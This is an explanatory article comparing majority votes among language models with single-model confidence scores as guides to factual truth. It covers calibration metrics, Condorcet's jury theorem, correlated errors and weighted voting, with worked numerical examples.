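# Majority Voting Among AI Models Versus a Single Model's Confidence as a Guide to Truth

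## What a vote among models measures and what a confidence score measures

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, following patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Some of its answers to factual questions are false. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Hallucinations read much like correct answers, so anyone who relies on a model needs some sign of which answers to believe. Without a human checker or a reference work, one can ask several models the same question and take the majority answer, or ask a single model and measure its confidence.

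### One question, two procedures

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that each have a single indisputable answer. One of the questions is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the answer is Michio Sugeno. Suppose five models receive this question. Three reply "Michio Sugeno" and the other two each name a different researcher, so Sugeno wins the vote with three of five. Now suppose one of the five receives the question again, with a request to state its confidence as a percentage, and replies "Michio Sugeno, 90%".

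Both procedures give the same name, but their percentages measure different things. The 60% is the share of this particular set of models that chose the name, and it would be 60% whether or not Sugeno had won the award. The 90% is a claim about how likely the answer is to be right, and one can test it only over many questions, by checking whether nine in ten answers given with 90% confidence are right. The procedures would have given different names if the model that reported its confidence had been one of the two dissenters. Its percentage would then have been attached to a wrong name, which the vote would have overruled.

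A vote can also produce no majority. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title. The disagreement is still useful, because someone who doesn't know the right title can tell from it that at least two of the three are wrong.

So a panel can choose the wrong answer and still give a useful warning about it. Studies often conflate these two tasks. The natural measure of choosing is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Warning requires scoring true answers higher than false ones, so that the lowest-scoring answers can be checked first. A third task is giving accurate probabilities, so that answers rated 90% likely are right 90% of the time. A result about one task does not carry over to the others. Even if voting raises accuracy, a unanimous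 vote may not be a good sign of truth, and a four-to-one split may not mean an 80% chance of being right.

### Counting the answers

A majority vote returns the answer that a set of models or samples gives most often. That answer may not have more than half the votes, so "plurality" would be more precise, but "majority" is the usual term in the literature.

The ballots can all come from one model. A language model usually picks each next piece of text with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls, and so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned this into a method. They had a model write out its reasoning and a final answer, repeated the run up to 40 times, threw the reasoning away and counted the final answers. With answers $a_1,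 \dots, a_m$ from $m$ runs, the method returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if run $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. This is self-consistency. Wang and colleagues describe it as a "self-ensemble", in contrast to an ordinary ensemble, which pools the outputs of separately trained models.

The formula does not change if the ballots come from different models. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version, in which a budget of $N$ responses is split evenly over a set of models. This reduces to self-consistency when the set has one model, and each model casts a single ballot when it has $N$.

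Cross-model agreement is the share of different models that give the most common answer, three fifths in the Sugeno example. For repeated runs of one model, the corresponding share is $C = n_{\text{maj}}/K$, the size of the largest group divided by the number of samples. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, points out that this share has a minimum that depends on the question. On a four-option multiple-choice test, it cannot fall below about a quarter, even if the model picks at random. The minimum is higher for a small panel. If five models choose among four options, at least two must agree, so agreement is at least 40%. On an open question, all five can give different answers, so agreement can drop to 20%. Sixty percent agreement is therefore weaker evidence on a multiple-choice test than on an open question.

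Counting votes requires deciding which answers are the same. This is trivial for multiple-choice questions. In mathematics, Till and colleagues treat two responses as equal if their final answers are mathematically equivalent, whatever the reasoning. Free text is harder, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed grouping two answers together if each entails the other, given the question, and later work has widely adopted this test. They used a smaller language model to judge entailment and checked its judgements by labelling 300 answers by hand. The grouping was 92.7% correct on one set of trivia questions and 95.5% correct on a set of conversational questions.

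The remaining errors matter, and some are not clearly errors. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some responses were "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the test put them in separate groups, and the model looked uncertain when its answers differed only in how specific they were. In a vote, the same split can change the winner. If 1 October 1998 gets two votes, 1998 gets one and 1999 gets two, strict grouping produces a tie between 1 October 1998 and 1999, while looser grouping gives 1998 a win by three to two. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared several automatic groupings with a human annotator's, and none matched it fully.

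Longer answers make several claims, so two answers may agree on some and differ on others. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) breaks each response into claims and divides the number of claims that two responses share by the number that appear in either. The result measures how much the two responses agree, but unlike a vote, it doesn't pick a winner. For short biographies, Farquhar and colleagues turned each claim into a question that the claim would answer, had the model answer that question afresh several times, and grouped the replies.

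### Scores from a single model

Different ways of getting a confidence score from one model measure different things. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) illustrates three of them with an arithmetic example in which the model is asked for 952 − 55 and answers 897.

Token probability is the probability that the model itself put on the text "897" as it wrote it. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product over its tokens,

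$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x),$$

where $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. Each factor is at most 1, so long answers score low just for being long, and researchers often average the logarithms of the factors instead of adding them up. A deeper difficulty, which Lin and colleagues stress, is that the number covers wordings and not claims. If a fact has twenty natural phrasings, each can have a low probability although the model puts almost no weight on any rival fact.

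P(True) avoids this problem by asking the model to judge its own answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed the model the original question and its proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and read off the probability of (A). This leaves only two tokens to compare, however many ways the answer could be phrased. The researchers also found that P(True) works better on short answers if the prompt first lists five of the model's own attempts at the question.

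Verbalized confidence is a probability that the model writes out when asked, such as "61%" or "medium". *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) contrasts it with the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in its answer. The two can differ widely because the written percentage is itself generated text, with its own token probabilities. Verbalized confidence is practical because it works with any model that outputs language, including commercial models whose token probabilities are hidden.

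Semantic entropy, the measure for which Kuhn and colleagues devised their grouping test, looks at how widely repeated answers spread over different meanings. One samples several answers, sorts them into groups $c$ by meaning, adds up the probability in each group and computes

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x).$$

The entropy is zero if every answer means the same thing and grows as the answers spread across different meanings. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Counted as three separate answers, these have an entropy of 0.94 (in natural logarithms). Merging the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33, which fits a model that strongly favors Paris.

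### Confidence as agreement with oneself

When token probabilities are unavailable, Farquhar and colleagues estimate $P(c \mid x)$ as the share of samples that fall in group $c$. Semantic entropy then uses the same counts as a self-consistency vote, but it summarizes the whole split instead of keeping only the largest group. For example, ten runs that split six to four and ten that split six, two and two have the same winner and the same 60% agreement, but the entropy is 0.67 for the first split and 0.95 for the second.

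Votes and confidence scores overlap, because some confidence scores measure agreement. Semantic entropy, usually described as a measure of one model's uncertainty, measures how much that model's answers agree with one another. Wei and colleagues ask a model each SimpleQA question 100 times and treat the share of the most frequent answer as a second measure of confidence, alongside the model's stated percentage. Till and colleagues instead compute the entropy over answers pooled from several models. P(True) also combines confidence with agreement when the prompt includes five sampled attempts, since the model can compare the answer it is judging with its own attempts.

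Answers sampled from one model and answers collected from several models vary for different reasons. Farquhar and colleagues vary only the random seed, so their method catches arbitrary answers, which change even when nothing relevant has changed. An error that the model learned from its training text comes out the same every time, and the entropy is then zero. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model hallucinated, all its sampled responses fell into one meaning group in 39% of cases on a set of ambiguous questions and in 99% on a set of financial summaries. Other models, with other training data, may not share the error and can then outvote it, but they may also share it. How much a panel adds depends on how independent its members' errors are, and independence is also the condition behind Condorcet's eighteenth-century theorem on majority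 verdicts.

Stated percentages and P(True) are less like voting, because a model can give 55% confidence to an answer it would repeat on every run. But the difference between agreement and confidence is partly one of degree, since a measure can draw on a single response from one model, repeated responses from that model, or responses from many models.

### How to grade a score

A score is calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual summary of how far a model misses this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the $n$ answers into $M$ bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in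 it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

AUROC measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for scores that do no better than chance and 1 for scores that rank every right answer above every wrong one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged. The Brier score reflects both calibration and separation. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and lower is better.

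Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 800 right. Model A attaches 80% confidence to every answer, which matches its accuracy but doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Model B attaches 95% to 600 answers, of which 570 are right, and 40% to the other 400, of which 230 are right. Its scores do help separate right answers from wrong ones, but 40% is too low for the second group, where 57.5% are right.

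Model A's ECE is 0 because it gives every answer 80% confidence and 80% of its answers are right. Its scores are all the same, so they don't help identify the 200 wrong answers, and its AUROC is 0.5. Model B's confidence matches its accuracy in its confident group. In the other group, it gives 40% confidence to answers that are right 57.5% of the time. That gap of 17.5 points on two fifths of the questions makes its ECE 0.07. Its AUROC compares each of the 800 right answers with each of the 200 wrong ones. Of the 160,000 pairs, the right answer has the higher score in 96,900, the scores tie in 56,200, and the wrong answer has the higher score in 6,900. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.78.

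| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 80% | 0.07 | 0.139 | 0.78 |
| Model B, with 40% relabelled as 57.5% | 80% | 0 | 0.126 | 0.78 |

By ECE alone, A is the better model. For most purposes B is, and B's fault is easy to repair: anyone with a few hundred questions whose answers are known can discover that "40%" means 57.5% and relabel it. No relabelling can help A, because its score contains no information to relabel. (B's fault is also an unusual one. Models more often err by claiming too much, as *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds.)

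The ranking is useful for selective answering, where a system answers only if the score passes a threshold. The share of questions it answers is its coverage. Model A can only answer all the questions or none. With a threshold of 90%, Model B answers 600 questions, a coverage of 60%, and gets 95% of them right, so it gives 30 wrong answers instead of 200.

The best threshold depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues suggest a scoring rule with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −$p$ for a wrong answer. An answer with probability $q$ of being right then earns $q - (1-q)p$ on average, which is positive only if $q$ exceeds $p/(1+p)$. At $p = 9$ the break-even point is 90%. B earns 570 − 270 = 300 points if it answers only the 600 questions it is confident about, but scores −1,000 if it answers everything. At $p = 1$ the break-even point is 50%, so a system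 that took B's "40%" literally would abstain on those 400 questions, even though answering them would earn 230 − 170 = 60 points. A good ranking is enough if someone can tune the threshold on questions with known answers. Without such questions, the system needs calibrated probabilities.

All of this applies to votes as well. The split in a panel is a score, so one can compute its AUROC or set a threshold on it. It can't be taken as a probability until somebody has checked it against how often the majority is right. Otherwise, a unanimous vote would mean that the answer is certain. Ding therefore treats agreement as a score to be tested, even where calculating ECE requires treating it as a percentage.

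### Why accuracy is not the same as truthfulness

Most studies of voting report accuracy, which counts an abstention and a falsehood alike as failures. The difference matters to a reader who wants to avoid believing false things. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test built around popular misconceptions, counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. A model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful by that definition, so the test grades informativeness separately. The best model tested at the time was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%.

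SimpleQA grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the third grade can change which model ranks higher. In results from 2024, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, was correct on 38.2% of the questions and incorrect on 60.8%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was correct on 28.9% and incorrect on 36.1%, and left 35.0% unattempted. Under the penalty rule, Claude scores higher than GPT-4o if an incorrect answer loses more than about 0.38 of a point, which is a low penalty for most settings where people would want a second opinion.

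Kalai and colleagues argue that grading by accuracy alone contributes to hallucinations, because a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when uncertain. Some newer tests therefore penalize wrong guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), for example, scores a wrong answer below an abstention in its main index, and separately reports accuracy and the rate at which a model guesses wrongly when it lacks the right answer. Accuracy also depends on the answer key. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, for reasons such as ambiguous wording or conflicting sources.

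The problem is worse for votes, because many experiments on voting use multiple-choice questions. Each model has to pick an option, and the vote has to return one rather than abstain. If five models split two, one, one and one over four options, the option with two votes counts as the panel's answer, just as a unanimous choice would.

Letting models vote "I don't know" helps only partly, because they sometimes guess anyway. Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. When Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell, and even their largest model chose the new option too seldom. When a model does decline to answer, its stated confidence adds little, since *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that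 this figure is almost always near zero. The vote also needs a rule for counting "I don't know". If two models answer "Michio Sugeno" and three say they don't know, the panel abstains if those three count as votes, and unanimously accepts the name if they don't.

The other remedy is to keep the forced choice but discard the answer if agreement falls below a threshold. This lets the panel abstain, but whether it abstains on the right questions depends on how reliably correct answers get more agreement than wrong ones, and accuracy does not measure that.

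## What probability theory predicts when models share mistakes

### Condorcet's theorem

The argument for majority voting goes back to the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet, who published a theorem about juries in 1785. A jury chooses between two verdicts, one of which is correct. The theorem has two premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls competence and independence. Competence means that every juror has the same probability $p$ of being right, and that $p$ is more than one half. Independence means that learning whether one juror is right tells you nothing about whether another is. If both premises hold, larger juries are more likely to reach the right verdict, and the probability approaches 1 as the jury grows. (The comparison is between juries of odd size, which cannot tie.)

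Jurors like these behave like tosses of a coin that is biased towards the truth. Over many tosses the share of correct ones settles near $p$, and since $p$ is above one half, the correct side gets the majority. Five models that are each right 80% of the time give a correct majority if three, four or five of them are right:

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.8)^3(0.2)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.8)^4(0.2)+(0.8)^5 = 0.2048+0.4096+0.3277=0.942.$$

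If five models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote cuts the error rate from 20% to about 6%. With three such models, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when the models are each right less than half the time. The majority of five independent models at 40% is right only 32% of the time, and adding more models lowers that further.

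Independence also determines how far to trust a particular vote. Suppose $r$ models give one answer and a smaller number $w$ give the other. Writing $q$ for $1-p$, the odds that the larger group is right are

$$\frac{p^r q^w}{q^r p^w}=\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{r-w},$$

so only the margin matters. At 80% accuracy, each extra vote of margin multiplies the odds by four. A 3–2 vote gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, which is no better than asking one model. A 4–1 vote gives 64 to 1, or 98.5%, and a unanimous vote gives 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. Even under Condorcet's ideal conditions, then, the share of votes is a poor probability: a 60% share means an 80% chance of being right, and an 80% share means 98.5%.

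Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, look at the same ideal panel from the position of a user who sees the separate answers and doesn't know the truth. They call dissent visible if at least two of the $K$ models are on each side, which happens with probability

$$P_{\text{vis}} = 1 - q^{K-1}(Kp+q) - p^{K-1}(Kq+p).$$

As the panel grows, the probability of a visible split and the majority's accuracy both approach 1, but at different speeds. With 20 models that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the user sees a split on about 61% of questions. If each model is right at least 80% of the time, a correct majority is more likely than a visible split for any panel size. Below 80%, a split eventually becomes more likely as models are added. This happens at 6 models if each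 is right 60% of the time, at 14 if 70%, and at 32 if 75%.

A split vote is therefore no evidence that voting has failed, but a narrow majority is less likely to be right. Fourteen models that are each right 70% of the time give a majority that is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 vote, so it is sensible for a user to trust the answer less after a narrow vote.

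The $p$ in these formulas is the chance of being right on a particular question, which can't be determined from a model's average score on a test. Sasahara and colleagues give the example of a test where $p$ is 0.51 on half the questions and 0.89 on the other half. The average is 0.70, but a 14-model majority is right only about 76% of the time, while the formula for a uniform 0.70 gives 93.8%. The extra models help a great deal on the easy half, where each model was already usually right, and hardly at all on the hard half. Having the same questions be hard for every model is enough on its own to break independence over the test as a whole.

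### A trap that catches every model

Models can make correlated errors even if they never see one another's answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point about secret ballots, where voters who don't influence one another can still share evidence, concepts and methods. These common causes make their errors coincide. For language models, the common causes include overlapping training text and misleading wording in the question.

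Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, represents shared mistakes with a common shock. For example, five models might answer yes/no questions, 10% of which contain a trap that makes all five wrong. On the other 90%, each model errs independently with probability 1/9. Each model is then wrong on $0.1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 0.2$ of the questions. Its accuracy is still 80%, so testing the models one at a time would not reveal that they share mistakes.

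The majority is always wrong on the trap questions. On the others, each model is right with probability 8/9, so the majority is right on

$$0.9\left[\binom{5}{3}\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^3\left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^2+\binom{5}{4}\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^4\left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)+\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^5\right]=0.9\times 0.9885=0.890$$

of all questions. All five models are right together on $0.9\,(8/9)^5 = 0.499$ of the questions. They are wrong together on the trap questions and, very rarely, by coincidence on one of the others: $0.1 + 0.9\,(1/9)^5 = 0.100$. A unanimous panel is therefore right with probability $0.499/(0.499+0.100) = 0.833$.

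| | Independent errors | Common shock |
|---|---|---|
| Each model right | 80% | 80% |
| Majority right | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| All five agree | 32.8% | 59.9% |
| Right after a 5–0 vote | 99.9% | 83.3% |
| Right after a 4–1 vote | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Right after a 3–2 vote | 80.0% | 88.9% |
| AUROC of the vote split | 0.85 | 0.34 |

The shock lowers the vote's accuracy by about five points, but the vote still beats any single member by nine. It weakens agreement as a sign of truth far more. Unanimity becomes almost twice as common, and the chance that a unanimous answer is wrong rises from one in a thousand to one in six. In this example a divided panel is more trustworthy than a unanimous one, because the panel splits only on questions that are not traps. With an AUROC of 0.34, someone who checked the answers with the least agreement first would do worse at finding errors than someone who checked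 at random.

That reversal depends on misleading questions fooling every model every time. In practice, a misleading question will usually fool some models and not others, so agreement will keep some of its value. But shared errors still tend to occur in the votes with the most agreement, which look the safest.

Shared mistakes also make close votes rarer. Votes of 3–2 occur on 25.6% of questions in the independent panel, but on only 8.8% in the panel with the common shock. Sasahara and colleagues call such a shortfall a "dissent deficit" and propose it as evidence of dependence. Easy questions and unequal accuracies also reduce the number of split votes, so one has to adjust for both before inferring dependence.

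Separating trap questions from ordinary ones makes the errors independent within each group, but Condorcet's theorem still doesn't apply to the trap questions, because the models have no chance of getting them right. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as a fundamental tension between the premises of independence and competence. Holding more of the common causes fixed makes independence more plausible, but it also makes it more certain that some of the resulting groups contain questions on which most voters are wrong. A very large panel will be right on the questions where $p$ exceeds one half and wrong on those where it falls short, so its accuracy approaches the share of questions where $p$ exceeds one half. Here that share is 90%, and adding more models doesn't change it.

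Repeated samples from one model, on a given question and with fixed settings, are independent draws with a fixed probability $p$ of being correct, as Sasahara and colleagues point out. If $p$ is 0.4 on a yes/no question, taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. The amount of disagreement among the samples can't reveal this problem, because the expected disagreement is the same for $p$ and $1-p$. Samples from a model that is right 40% of the time split exactly as often as samples from one that is right 60% of the time.

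### The ceiling, and why pairwise correlations don't reveal it

The all-wrong rate, which Chen writes as $\beta$, is the share of questions on which every model in the panel is wrong. Chen uses it to state a limit on every method that returns one of the members' answers, whether by a plain vote, a weighted vote, a cascade, or a router that picks one model per question. Its accuracy cannot exceed $1-\beta$. The proof takes one line: when every member is wrong, any answer taken from a member is wrong too. It follows that the most such a method can gain over the best single model is

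$$(1-\beta)-a_{\text{best}} = \Pr[\text{best model wrong}]-\beta,$$

where $a_{\text{best}}$ is the best model's accuracy. The gain can only come from questions that the best model gets wrong and some other member gets right.

The limit does not apply to a system that reads several answers and writes a new one. For the methods it covers, the limit is hard to reach, because that would require knowing which model to believe on each question. In the common-shock example, $\beta$ is just over 10%, so the limit is just under 90%. A plain majority vote already reaches 89.0%, so a cleverer way of counting those five models' votes could add less than one percentage point, which would not be worth the effort.

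Estimating $\beta$ requires questions with known answers, but it can be done before a voting system is built. If all the models miss the same 10 questions out of 100, the exact 95% confidence interval for $\beta$ runs from about 5% to 18%, which puts the ceiling on accuracy between about 82% and 95%. Questions that every model gets wrong are usually rare, so a small test gives only an imprecise estimate of $\beta$.

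Researchers more often report pairwise correlations, which say how strongly two models tend to be wrong on the same questions. For a panel of two, that is all one needs. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) has an example with models that are wrong 10% and 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of questions. If the better model errs only where the other does, both are wrong on 5%. On yes/no questions, disagreement would expose nine in ten of the better model's errors in the independent case and none in the other, although the accuracies are identical. The correlation $\rho$ settles which case holds, through

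$$\Pr[\text{both wrong}] = e_1e_2+\rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)},$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two error rates. In the common-shock panel $\rho$ is 0.44 for every pair, and the formula gives $0.04 + 0.071 = 0.111$.

With three or more models this no longer works. Chen shows that two panels can have the same accuracies and the same pairwise correlations but different all-wrong rates, using a case where each of three models is wrong half the time. The point is easier to see with better models. Suppose models A, B and C answer ten yes/no questions, and consider two ways their mistakes could fall:

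| Question | Wrong in panel 1 | Wrong in panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | none | none |
| 7 | none | A |
| 8 | A and B | B |
| 9 | A and C | C |
| 10 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both panels, every model is right on eight of the ten questions and every pair is wrong together on exactly one, so all the pairwise correlations are 0.375. The models in panel 1 are never all wrong at once, but those in panel 2 are all wrong on one question. Panel 1's majority is right on seven questions, which is worse than any of its members, while panel 2's is right on nine.

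So the panel with the higher ceiling has the less accurate majority vote. A low all-wrong rate means that at least one member nearly always gives the right answer, but the right answer may still be outvoted. No one could tell the two panels apart without an answer key, because both produce seven unanimous votes and three 2–1 votes, with each model as the lone dissenter once.

To get from pairs to whole panels, then, one has to assume something about how errors are related. A common assumption is the Gaussian copula, a model borrowed from statistics in which each language model has a hidden score on each question, made up of a part that all the models share and a part of its own, and errs if the score falls below a threshold. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, work out what an infinitely large panel would achieve under this assumption.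 With single-model accuracy $\alpha$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the hidden scores, the error rate of the best possible way of combining the answers is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.5$ this is about 11.7%. However many such models one adds, accuracy stops at about 88%.

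Under the same assumption the all-wrong rate of an ever larger panel goes to zero, because somebody always gets lucky. In the common-shock model it never falls below the share of trap questions. Both assumptions can match the same accuracies and pairwise correlations, and yet, as Chen proves, the ratio between their all-wrong rates grows without limit as the panel grows. In the largest set of mathematics problems that Chen examined, the observed rate was about 2.5 times the copula's prediction. (The correlation of the hidden scores is not the same number as the correlation of the errors themselves. Chen reports that confusing them, as an earlier version of the analysis did, turned that factor of 2.5 into a spurious 32.)

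### Agreeing on the same wrong answer

On a yes/no question, models that are all wrong must agree. On an open question, they may give different wrong answers, and their disagreement is then a sign of error. Comparing answers cannot reveal an error when every model gives the same wrong answer. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, calls the frequency of this case the shared-error floor and derives a formula for it from two assumptions.

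The first concerns difficulty. Each question has its own probability $p$ that a model gets it right, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. The mean is the models' average accuracy $a$, and the spread is set so that the errors of two models have correlation $\rho$. Liu also assumes that each question has one particularly attractive wrong answer. A model that errs gives that answer with probability $s$, and otherwise gives a wrong answer that no other model gives. For a panel of $M$ models the floor is

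$$\text{Floor}=s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j},\qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1.$$

The product is the probability that all $M$ models are wrong, and $s^M$ is the probability that they then all choose the attractive error.

Take three models with $a = 0.8$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $s = 0.7$. Then $k = 1$ and $(1-a)k = 0.2$, and the product is

$$\frac{0.2}{1}\times\frac{1.2}{2}\times\frac{2.2}{3}=0.2\times0.6\times0.733=0.088.$$

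One model is wrong 20% of the time. When it is wrong, the question is probably hard, so a second model is wrong 60% of the time. When both are wrong, the third is wrong 73% of the time. Multiplying these three rates together and then by $0.7^3 = 0.343$ gives a floor of 0.030. If the errors were independent, the floor would be $0.2^3 \times 0.343 = 0.0027$, so the correlation makes undetectable errors about eleven times as common.

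All three models are wrong on 8.8% of questions, but on nearly two thirds of those their answers are not all the same. Voting cannot produce the right answer to these questions, though a system that abstains unless the models are unanimous would avoid the error. In this example, a unanimous answer is right 95.7% of the time. On yes/no questions, where $s$ is 1, the figure would be 88.4%. How well disagreement warns of errors therefore depends on the number of plausible wrong answers as well as the correlation.

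The word "floor" is a little misleading, because the number falls as the panel grows. Five models with the same $a$, $\rho$ and $s$ would have a floor of 1.0%. The floor falls because the calculation assumes that each erring model has a separate chance of avoiding the attractive answer. If a misconception is so widespread that every model holds it, as in the common-shock example, adding models doesn't help. This resembles one of Liu's cases, in which four models followed textbook convention and gave an enthalpy of formation per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram.

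Assuming a single attractive error is also too simple for some tests. On a multiple-choice test with ten options, the formula with one attractive error predicted a floor of 0.41, but the observed floor was 0.14. Liu therefore also gives a version with several attractive errors, chosen with probabilities $s_1, s_2, \dots$. This version replaces $s^M$ with $\sum_j s_j^M$ and predicted a floor of 0.155 for the same test.

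Liu's companion formula for the accuracy of the vote generously counts ties as correct, which matters with three models. In the example above, at least two models are right on 81.6% of questions. On another 4.9%, one is right and the other two give different wrong answers, producing a three-way tie. Counting these ties as correct gives an accuracy of 86.5%, whereas breaking them at random would give 83.2%.

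All the inputs to both formulas come from questions with known answers, and Liu estimates that a few hundred such questions are enough. With those answers, somebody can use the formulas to predict how a panel will behave on similar questions.

### Letting confidence into the vote

A plain vote can also fail without any shared errors, if one model is much better than the rest. Suppose three models err independently and are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The majority is right if all three are, if the best model and exactly one of the others are, or if the two weaker models are right and the best is wrong:

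$$0.9(0.6)^2 + 2(0.9)(0.6)(0.4) + 0.1(0.6)^2 = 0.324+0.432+0.036=0.792.$$

The best model alone would answer 90% of questions correctly. The two weaker models outvote it on 18% of questions, and it is right on four fifths of those.

Nitzan and Paroush studied how groups of unequal ability should decide in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), with examples such as a firm whose heads of production, marketing and personnel make its decisions. The answer for independent voters, which Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, also prove, is to give each vote a weight proportional to

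$$w_i=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i},$$

provided that the two answers are equally likely beforehand. This is Bayes' rule in another form. A vote from a model that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of its answer by 9, and a vote from a 60% model multiplies them by 1.5. Adding logarithms does the same as multiplying odds.

The weights in the example are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41 (in natural logarithms). The two weaker models have a combined weight of 0.81, so they can never overrule the best one, and accuracy returns to 90%. Their votes no longer affect which answer is chosen, but they still affect how much to trust it, so they can help a user decide which answers to check. If both agree with the best model, the odds that its answer is correct are $9 \times 1.5 \times 1.5 = 20.25$ to 1, or 95%. If both disagree, the odds are $9/2.25 = 4$ to 1, or 80%.

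*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends the rule to questions with $K$ options, where the weight becomes $\log\frac{(K-1)p_i}{1-p_i}$. A model that is right 40% of the time would get a negative weight on yes/no questions but a positive one on four-option questions, where random guessing is right only 25% of the time. The paper also proves that the weighted vote is more accurate than any individual member unless one member's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined. If three members are right 90%, 80% and 80% of the time, no weight is that large, and the vote is right 92.8% of the time. If all the members are equally accurate, their weights are equal and a plain majority is the best possible rule.

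These proofs assume that the models' answers are independent given the correct answer, and their conclusions can fail badly when that assumption is false. In the ten-question example, Panel 1 consists of three equally accurate models, and its plain majority was less accurate than any of them. Weighted voting can fail for the same reason. Two models at 80% have a combined weight of 2.77, enough to overrule a model at 90%. But if the two are near-copies that always give the same answer, they should count as one model, and the 90% model's answer is favored at odds of 9 to 4. Correlation also affects which models to include. According to Turkmen and colleagues, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models when errors are independent, but when errors are correlated, a weaker model that fails on different questions may be a better choice.

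The $p_i$ in the formula can be a model's confidence in a particular answer instead of its average accuracy, so that a model counts for more on questions where its confidence is high. In theory, combining voting with confidence this way is better than using either alone, but in practice it needs calibrated confidence. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence but is right only 60% of the time on such questions. Its weight is 2.94, so it outweighs two models that report 80% confidence and are right 80% of the time, whose weights add up to 2.77. Yet when those two agree against it, they are right 91% of the time. A plain vote ignores confidence and would have chosen their answer.

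### When a share of votes is a probability

When errors were independent, a 60% vote share corresponded to an 80% chance that the majority was right. With the common shock, a 100% share corresponded to an 83% chance. The share understates the majority's reliability in the first case and overstates it in the second, so it should be calibrated under some conditions in between.

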